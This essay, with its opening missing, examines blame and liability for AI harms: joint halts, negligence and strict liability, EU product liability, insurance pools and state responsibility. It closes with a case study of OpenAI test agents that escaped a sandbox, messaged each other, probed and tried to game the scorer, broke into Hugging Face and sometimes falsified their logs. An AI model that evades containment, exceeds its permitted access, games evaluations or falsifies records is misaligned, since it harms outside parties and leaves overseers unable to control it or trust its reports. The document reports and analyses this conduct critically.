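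Competitive pressure can still be a partial excuse. A company that would collapse if it stopped alone is less blameworthy than one that could easily survive waiting. But pressure reduces blame only for continuing to build, not for skipping tests the developer could have run or hiding an incident. The developer still has to answer to the people it harmed.

### The duty to seek a joint halt

Anyone who uses Glover's form of the replaceability defence already accepts that it would be better if nobody built the system. Parfit argues that people who have done the best they can alone should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better. If they could persuade the group to act, they ought to do so. A developer that cannot usefully stop alone therefore has a duty to try to arrange a joint halt.

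In the example, a developer that is willing to stop needs only two others to join it, because if any three of the five hold back, only two dangerous models remain and the harm does not occur. The developer could promise publicly to stop if two others do, accept inspectors, and ask the government to make the arrangement lawful and binding. If the others refuse, it has still done much of what it owed. If it makes no offer, or lobbies against rules that would also bind its rivals, its claim that it has no choice is much less convincing.

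Amodei avoids part of this argument because he thinks stopping AI development would be undesirable even if everyone did it. He therefore can't rely on replaceability alone and has to defend continued development on its merits. But he favours a joint slowdown, so he has the same kind of duty to work for one.

The philosopher Virginia Held extended such duties to people who have no organisation. In a 1970 paper, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, she considered strangers who happen to be present when somebody needs help. If any reasonable person could see what they should do together, they can be responsible for not doing it. If the right action is not obvious, they can still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide what to do.

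The developers disagree about whether to limit perplexity, overall capability or the speed of AI research, so it would be unfair to blame them for not adopting one particular limit. It is fairer to ask why they have no body that can choose a limit and apply it to them all. The regular meetings they agreed to in the White House accord have no power to slow anyone down.

Held's strangers only have to talk to each other, while developers have competing interests and must obey antitrust law. These obstacles make a failure to organise more forgivable. But the developers have had years rather than minutes, and they can afford lawyers and diplomats. Blame should also depend on what each developer did, so a company that proposed a workable agreement should bear less of it than one that rejected the proposal.

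### Employees, investors and states

Employees can often say truthfully that someone else would do their job. This is more convincing from a junior programmer than from one of the few hundred researchers whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to the leading companies. Refusing can also cost employees their income, so it would be harsh to demand that all of them resign. They can act together more easily than their employers can, because they talk to each other every day and can sign a joint letter, as more than 1,300 of them did in support of pacing. Even employees who could be replaced have a duty to report dangers that only insiders can see.

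Investors know less about what happens inside a developer, and a small shareholder has almost no influence. Parfit warned that ordinary morality works best in small communities, where a person who does great harm usually gives somebody grounds to complain. Millions of people can own a little of an AI company through their pensions without feeling that they have done anything. A large investor has less excuse, because when a developer wants to raise $30 billion, that investor can make independent audits a condition of funding and ask other investors to do the same.

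States may contribute less directly to a disaster than developers do, but they have a greater duty to prevent it because only they can bind unwilling companies. The American government cannot plausibly say it was powerless over American developers after it took one of their best models offline with a letter. It can say that China might continue development, and China can say the same about the United States. But a government that relies on this excuse has the same duty as a developer to find out whether its rival would accept a joint halt, and it can use embassies, intelligence agencies and a regular dialogue on AI to do so.

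## Who pays: liability law when many contributed

Liability law determines who must pay for a harm after it happens, which is a narrower question than who deserves blame. A company may owe money even if it was careful, or owe nothing despite being careless because its victims cannot prove their case. When several parties contributed to the harm, courts also have to divide the damages among them and decide who covers the share of any party that cannot pay.

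### Four kinds of claim

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person pays for harm even after taking reasonable care, and American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everybody shares, such as the right to clean water, and governments bring most of these cases.

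| Claim | What a victim must prove, besides the harm | What would be hard in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, broke it, and foreseeably caused the harm | Identifying a precaution that would have worked |
| Strict liability | The activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the harm | Persuading a court to treat AI like explosives |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Showing that a model's behaviour was a defect |
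| Public nuisance | The developer interfered unreasonably with a public right, and (for private victims) the victim suffered a special injury | Tying one developer to a harm spread across the public |

California law generally makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, a rule the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its analysis of an AI bill. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that a victim has to name something reasonable the developer could have done differently, and that under current law "don't build it" does not count. A court can therefore find a developer negligent for testing a hacking agent with an open internet connection, but is unlikely to do so for training a dangerous model with all the usual precautions.

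Strict liability would apply to the decision to build. Weil thinks courts could classify training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable systems as abnormally dangerous. The rule covers only uncommon activities, but this limit is a much smaller problem for claims about training frontier models, which only a few companies do, than for claims about everyday chatbots.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies jointly responsible for cleaning up lead paint in old houses, although nobody could say whose paint was on which wall. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer because it did not want to extend the doctrine to lawful products. California's attorney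 general is now suing OpenAI under the same doctrine (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

### Splitting a $10 billion loss

Suppose an AI agent does $10 billion of damage. A court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to a business customer that gave the agent too much access, and 10 percent to a cloud provider that ignored warnings. The developer can pay only $1 billion, while the other two can pay whatever they owe.

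Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer owes $6 billion but pays $1 billion, leaving the victims $5 billion short. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $10 billion from any one of the three defendants, which can then ask the others to contribute. If the customer and the cloud provider divide the missing $5 billion in proportion to their fault, the customer pays an extra $3.75 billion and the cloud provider an extra $1.25 billion.

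| Rule | Developer pays | Customer pays | Cloud provider pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Joint and several | $1 billion | $6.75 billion | $2.25 billion | Nothing |
| Joint and several only for a defendant with more than half the fault | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |

Texas uses the rule in the last row, which protects minor wrongdoers from paying for major ones. It doesn't help these victims, because the only defendant who owes the full amount doesn't have the money. In California, liability is joint and several for medical bills and lost income, but only several for pain and suffering.

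Joint and several liability makes the cloud provider pay more than twice its share, but somebody has to bear the missing $5 billion, and the victims did nothing wrong. The rule also gives cloud providers a reason to check a customer's safeguards, or to insist on insurance, before renting out chips. However, they might refuse to deal with small developers at all, which would concentrate the industry further.

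The rule applies only to parties that are themselves liable. The factory that made the chips may be a cause of the harm under the NESS test, but it would normally owe nothing, because supplying a sound chip to a lawful customer is not negligent.

### When nobody can tell whose system did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which of them had fired it. Under a rule now called alternative liability, the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable for all of it. The rule might help a hospital if AI agents from two careless developers broke into its computers on the same night, and the records showed that one of them had deleted patient files but not which one.

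The rule is easiest to defend when there are two suspects, because each has a 50 percent chance of being responsible. With 20 suspects, that chance falls to 5 percent.

About 200 companies had made DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. Judith Sindell did not know which company had made her mother's pills, but in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) the California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay in proportion to its sales unless it could show that it had not made the pills. The court later confirmed that each company owes only its own share, so if the companies in court sold 80 percent of the drug, victims recover 80 percent of their losses.

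Market-share liability suited DES because the pills were interchangeable, whereas AI models differ greatly. If a criminal used an unidentified chatbot to write malicious software, dividing the damages among developers by number of users would penalise a developer whose model usually refuses such requests. It would be better to require developers and their customers to keep records of what their agents do, so that fewer victims are left unable to identify the model involved.

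### Making one party pay for everything

Nuclear law avoids most of these disputes by channelling liability to the plant's operator. Under international conventions from the 1960s, the operator is liable for an accident even if the company that supplied the reactor was careless. Victims don't need to prove negligence or work out which supplier made the mistake. In return, the conventions allow a cap on the operator's liability and require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security.

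In AI, the obvious party to hold liable is the developer, which knows the most about the model and often has more money than its customers. But a developer has less control than the operator of a nuclear plant, who controls nearly everything on the site. The developer may not know, for example, which passwords a customer has given to an agent. If the developer paid for all the harm, customers would have less reason to be careful. The developer could recover money from them afterwards, but that would bring back many of the disputes that channelling is meant to avoid.

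### The new European rules

The European Union, by contrast, has given victims more parties to sue. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Member states must also write the new rules into national law, and Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill.

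The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes liability without fault. It covers software, including AI systems, whether installed or used through the cloud. Suppose a company builds a medical assistant on a frontier model and a defect in the model injures a patient. The company is liable as the manufacturer of the product, and the developer is liable as the manufacturer of a component. They are jointly and severally liable, and neither a contract nor a national law can cap what they owe the patient. They remain fully liable even if a criminal exploited a weakness in the product. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

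The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but gets help with the evidence:

- Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

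A manufacturer escapes liability if even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers will want to use this defence when their models behave unexpectedly. However, the directive's introductory text states that a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A court will have to decide whether the defect is a single bizarre action, which perhaps nobody could have discovered in advance, or the model's general tendency to do bizarre things, which the whole industry knew about. The second reading would close much of Matthias's responsibility gap, at least for compensation.

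The directive has two large gaps. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company gets nothing, and neither does a person who loses only money or privacy. The directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so it may not cover a model that escapes during an internal test.

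The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have given victims, including companies, access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a replacement, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act is enforced through fines and recalls, which do not compensate victims.

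### Open weights and modified models

The new directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption covers a student who publishes a model as a hobby. Alibaba would have more trouble claiming it, because a company can give a product away as part of its business, for instance to attract customers to its paid services. If another company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that company, not the model's publisher, is liable for the model's defects.

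Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it increases the danger and changes the product in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards certainly makes it more dangerous, but developers have known for years that people do this. If the developer included this in its risk assessment, the modification may not be "substantial" and, oddly, the person who removed the safeguards may not count as a manufacturer.

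The developer could still argue that its model was not defective when it was released. Victims could then recover from neither party under the directive, unless a court held that a model whose safeguards are easy to remove was defective from the start. Such a ruling seems reasonable for a model that can help with serious attacks, because buyers and bystanders are entitled to expect protection that withstands foreseeable misuse.

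The directive may also favour developers that give up control. A developer that hosts its own model can update it, and so remains liable for defects that arise from bad updates or missing security fixes. A developer that publishes the weights can release a better version but cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded. It may therefore face less liability for later defects, even though they pose a greater risk to the public.

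### California, Congress and the American courts

In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". In the $10 billion example, none of the three defendants could blame the agent, but each could still blame the other two, and the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

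In an important early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother who had sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide to treat its app as a product for claims about its design, but not about the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed her to pursue Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. They will have opportunities to rule on similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five private complaints against OpenAI in the same October week as the eight states' lawsuits.

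Several members of Congress want clearer rules for AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties have the best claim to such help because they never chose to use the system or accepted its terms. Even Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

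Other proposals could leave victims with fewer rights. In September, senators discussed a federal duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The same draft would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House draft from June would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that target the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

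The wording of such an override matters a great deal. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from adding "requirements" for medical devices also blocked many injury claims against the manufacturers. If Congress wants people to keep their right to sue AI developers, it should say so in the statute.

### Liability as a brake

Liability can slow development without anybody ordering a halt. Take a developer that can release a model now or test it for another six months. Waiting would cost $2 billion in lost profit, but would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the developer would have to pay for all the damage, waiting reduces its expected bill by

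(0.10 − 0.02) × $100 billion = $8 billion

The developer therefore waits. Its rivals face the same liability, so they also have a reason to wait, and the developer can worry less about losing the market to them. Regulators don't have to choose a limit on compute or perplexity.

Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI governance should rely mainly on liability, because it makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators take over. Their view looks more realistic for frontier AI. A developer that puts the risk of disaster at one in a million will not slow down, however large the potential damages, but a regulator could disagree with that estimate before anything went wrong. Lawsuits are also slow, and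 a case about one model could last through several generations of its successors.

Weil accepts many of the limits himself. *The limits of liability* (2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its methods, which lets weaker rivals catch up and so pushes the leaders to hurry. The developer has made a disaster more likely, but the connection is too remote for a lawsuit. This is a serious weakness when control is spread across many actors, because much of the danger comes from competitive pressure that no single company creates. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and many governments are immune from lawsuits over their own AI projects.

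### When the harm is larger than the company

The developer in the example waits only if it can pay $100 billion. Suppose that it has $20 billion. It cannot lose more than that, so waiting now reduces its expected bill by only

(0.10 − 0.02) × $20 billion = $1.6 billion

This is less than the $2 billion that waiting costs, so the developer releases the model at once. In general, for a harm H with probability p, a company with assets A expects to pay at most the smaller of p × H and p × A, so any harm beyond A has no effect on its decision. A developer could have much less to pay with than its market value suggests, because much of that value is the expectation of future profits, which could disappear on the day of the disaster. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because no plaintiffs or defendants would remain.

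Weil proposes strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure (Harvard College talk announcement, 2026). Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to "pull forward" the liability for a catastrophe, so that the developer pays while courts still function.

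In a near miss, a model does limited harm but reveals a fault that could have caused much worse harm. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* describes an AI that shows its hidden goals before it can escape human control, when a more capable one might have waited. Ordinary damages would cover only the limited harm that happened.

A simple version of the calculation goes as follows. A model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe for which the developer could pay practically nothing. The expected uncompensated harm is $1 billion. If the same fault has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss first, a court should add

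$1 billion / 0.10 = $10 billion

to the ordinary damages after the near miss. The developer then faces an expected cost of $1 billion, as it should. But if the chance of a near miss is only 0.5 percent, the award rises to $200 billion, and the developer is again unable to pay. The method therefore works only for dangers that usually give a warning. Weil concedes this, and it leaves out the case that worries Häggström most, in which people get no useful warning at all.

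The law is another obstacle. American courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If the near miss did $100 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 100 times the compensation. Jurors would also have to quantify the risk of catastrophe, about which experts disagree enormously. A developer that expects such an award has a strong reason to conceal its near misses, so the proposal would need strict reporting rules.

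### Insurance and state backing

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a say in whether a developer can proceed. Under Weil's plan, a developer could not train or deploy an advanced model without first finding insurance it could afford. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, and it doesn't share the developer's enthusiasm for the product. If no insurer would cover the model, the developer would have to stop. The requirement could therefore lead to a halt, but insurers rather than elected politicians would decide when.

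Insurers price car accidents well because they have records of millions of them and most happen separately. They have no record of AI catastrophes, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. A policy also has an upper limit. If the law required $50 billion of cover, neither the insurer nor the developer would have a financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $500 billion or $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance seems most useful for serious but limited harms, such as attacks on hospitals or power companies.

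Governments can cover losses beyond that limit, and in a large disaster they would probably have to. Japanese law made TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit but required it to have cover for only 120 billion yen. Compensation for the 2011 accident has passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. TEPCO could not have financed this alone, so a public fund advanced the money, which TEPCO and other nuclear companies are to repay over many years. But a free government guarantee would encourage AI developers to take more risks, so a government that guarantees their losses should charge for it and demand the right to inspect what it is insuring.

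The American nuclear industry has an insurance arrangement that may suit AI better. Each operator buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Each operator could therefore lose money if another has a serious accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons.

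A similar pool for frontier AI would make Google pay part of the bill for an accident at OpenAI, and vice versa. It is one of the few remedies that would affect the race between developers, because rivals that now gain when a competitor cuts corners would have a reason to object. However, the pool could not cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and Congress would have to make membership compulsory so that the most reckless developer could not stay out.

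### When several states contribute

A person injured by a foreign AI system may have no court to turn to, but their government can make a claim against another government. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. A private developer's conduct is not normally attributable to its government unless officials direct or control it. But a government is still responsible if it breaks its own duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm that starts on its territory. In an arbitration that ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States for damage from the fumes of a privately owned smelter near the border.

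The International Court of Justice applied a similar duty in 1949, after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It ordered Albania to pay everything Britain claimed, without reducing the amount to account for whoever had laid the mines.

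By analogy, if a government knows that its developers' agents keep breaking into foreign computers and does nothing, it might be responsible for the next attack. Governments disagree about whether this duty applies in full to cyberattacks, and about what would count as reasonable steps. The voluntary White House accord would be weak evidence that the government had taken them.

Suppose an American and a Chinese AI agent together bring down a third country's power grid after both governments ignored warnings. If two states commit the same wrongful act, the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility let the injured state hold each of them responsible, as long as it does not recover its loss twice. In this example, each government has separately broken its own duty, and the articles do not settle how to divide the damage. In a 2022 judgment on Uganda's part in the war in Congo, the International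 Court of Justice held that one of several contributors may sometimes have to repair the whole injury, while in other cases each pays for its part. The court gave no formula for deciding which approach applies.

Climate change is a closer parallel, since nearly every country contributes to it and none controls it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. An injured state can hold one contributor responsible even though many others contributed. To get compensation, the injured state must still show a sufficiently direct connection between the contributor's wrongful act and its own loss. The opinion is not binding, but it makes other states' contributions a poor legal defence for a government.

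States could agree on a clearer rule in advance, as they did for space. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault and even if a private company owns the satellite. States that launch together are jointly and severally liable. Because they would have to pay, many governments license private launches and require insurance. An AI treaty could similarly make states liable for damage their developers cause, which would give governments a financial reason to supervise those developers.

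Without such a treaty, the injured country would struggle to get a ruling. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent in advance. Even the space convention has led to negotiation rather than judgments. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and accepted 3 million in 1981.

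## A test case: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI trained the agents, ran the test and owned the network they escaped from, so this case is easier to judge than a disaster that several developers and governments contributed to. Many people and several other companies still played a part.

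### What the agents were supposed to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The agents worked in closed environments without direct internet access. For the test, OpenAI had disabled some of the safeguards that its commercial products use, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sells a version of it. The other, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, did most of the damage. In August, OpenAI published its own account, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

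Some tasks were impossible, which was part of the trouble. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI could not simply have removed all 198, because a test of improving models needs some tasks that no model has solved yet.

### What they did instead

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Much of this traffic was about cheating on the test. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Around 700 agents then took part in the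 attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI and METR explain the choice of target differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but it did not. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

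METR also found that agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Some looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all minor.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private code repositories, some private data, and passwords and other credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target* reported that they also used four accounts on four other public services. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

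### How people noticed

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through its automated monitoring. Its staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When they tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their requests were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to autonomous agents, but the company did not know whose they were.

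OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when agents in a later run were taking control of some of OpenAI's own computers. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the test and disclosed the attack on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

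OpenAI's first announcement gave a more flattering impression. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarized it as saying that OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then got in touch. The August report shows that OpenAI discovered the activity six days after the attack had ended. Many of the agents involved had stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, and METR does not know why the runs ended.

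METR's investigation also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment except about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. But OpenAI set the scope, which left out the incidents in May and the company's handling of the affair. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators influenced some editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for what its staff knew.

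### Three warnings

OpenAI's report shows that staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks:

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
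| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of a shared service, which had crashed | Staff took the service offline, fixed the known flaw and resumed tests on 7 July |

Within about a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again.

The on-call staff in June knew that agents were exchanging messages and exploring the network. Another team had seen forbidden internet access a month earlier, but the report does not establish whether the on-call staff knew about it. If they did not, many competent people might have given the same mistaken advice. This is the problem of many hands on a small scale, because the warning would have been much clearer to someone who had seen both pieces of evidence than to either team alone.

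The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. Staff had handled the software flaw competently and reported it to the supplier. But the episode was also evidence about the agents, which had taken over a service to get around a test's limits. Fixing one flaw did not make them less likely to look for another. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. They could have learned more by delaying the restart and having someone read the messages.

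OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart. It concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but an outsider cannot tell who should have acted. Thompson made the same complaint about the 9/11 Commission's report. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause or end a test when agents misbehave. If that was unclear in June, the people who designed the procedure are more to blame than whoever was on call that night.

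### Management and the board

Senior managers decided what to train the model for and how closely to watch it. OpenAI had known for a decade that models learn to exploit loopholes in their tasks. It later reviewed the research model's training and found that rewards had reinforced this behaviour, and that the model had tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often as training continued. Managers who ask for a persistent model have a particular duty to check what it does when it cannot succeed honestly.

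They could also have taken a fairly easy precaution. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it had given less attention to its research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the attack. Still, even a cruder monitor might have caught agents that openly discussed cheating.

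OpenAI points out that its commercial safeguards would have made such an attack much less likely. In its experiments, the instructions and software around its commercial products cut the models' tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but it makes OpenAI's decision about the test look worse, because the company had removed protections it knew were useful. Without them, the test needed stronger containment and closer supervision.

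A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices, and OpenAI says the repairs were subject to review through its safety governance. The report does not say what the committee knew in June. Directors cannot read every alert, but they owed the public a system that would bring them the serious ones. They share the blame for letting the tests continue if they were told that agents had escaped in May, and if they weren't told, they should have asked why they weren't.

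### Suppliers, regulators and Hugging Face

The shared service that the agents misused ran on software from JFrog. Flaws in that software helped cause the attack, but OpenAI operated this copy itself, and JFrog did not know about the flaws in advance. JFrog owed its customers reasonable care in writing the software and a quick repair once it learned of a problem, which is a much smaller responsibility than OpenAI's.

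Modal, a cloud computing company, was also involved without knowing it. One of its customers had left an application open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a base. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. The companies that rent chips to OpenAI were further removed, and OpenAI's report does not suggest they knew what the agents were doing. They could reasonably require a customer to monitor dangerous tests, but inspecting every experiment themselves would give them access to the secrets of developers they may compete with.

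Hugging Face owed its users reasonable security, and its security had weaknesses. It processed uploaded datasets in a way that let an attacker run commands, and 14 of its users' credentials were in a public dataset on its site. Its promise to alert staff within minutes "any day of the week" suggests that its response that weekend was too slow. But it found the intruders, stopped them and warned the public before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. In a negligence case, a California court could reduce Hugging Face's compensation if the company had also been careless, but that would not excuse OpenAI.

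Regulators had little chance to prevent the attack. California did not require developers to get approval for internal tests, and European law largely exempts research on models before release. Legislators made those choices, so they bear more responsibility than the officials who apply the rules. After the attack became public, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. His office announced a subpoena for information at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

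### Whether the agents' autonomy leaves a gap

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or planned the attack. Matthias's argument therefore seems to apply: the people who started the test could not have predicted what their machines would do, so perhaps nobody is to blame.

The evidence supports only a small part of that conclusion. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents get onto the internet against the rules and take over a shared service. In May, agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials, though it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time. Another escape that harmed an outsider was foreseeable, though its target and method were not.

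The scale of the attack was harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that she saw it as a major warning shot. Because she studies this kind of risk, her surprise suggests that a careful manager might have expected a few agents to misuse some stolen passwords, but not 700 of them to cooperate for days. OpenAI may deserve less blame for the extra harm caused by that cooperation, but there is little responsibility gap in this case beyond that.

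The agents are poor candidates for filling it. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds, which is one thing people look for when assigning blame, though philosophers can debate whether it is enough. But the agents cannot compensate Hugging Face or explain themselves to its users. Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, *Wall Street Journal*). California law already prevents developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in civil cases.

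### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco. His office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state makes two claims:

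- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI broke the law that the four nonprofits are also relying on, by testing dangerous models without adequate protection and by misleading the public about its safeguards.
- **Public nuisance.** Its practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at large.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a judge can compare OpenAI's promises with its recorded actions, such as the decision to continue after the June alert. The nuisance claim requires harm to the public, and the July attack mainly harmed one company. Bonta tries to address this by arguing that a future escape could affect any product or service that depends on a computer or the internet (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

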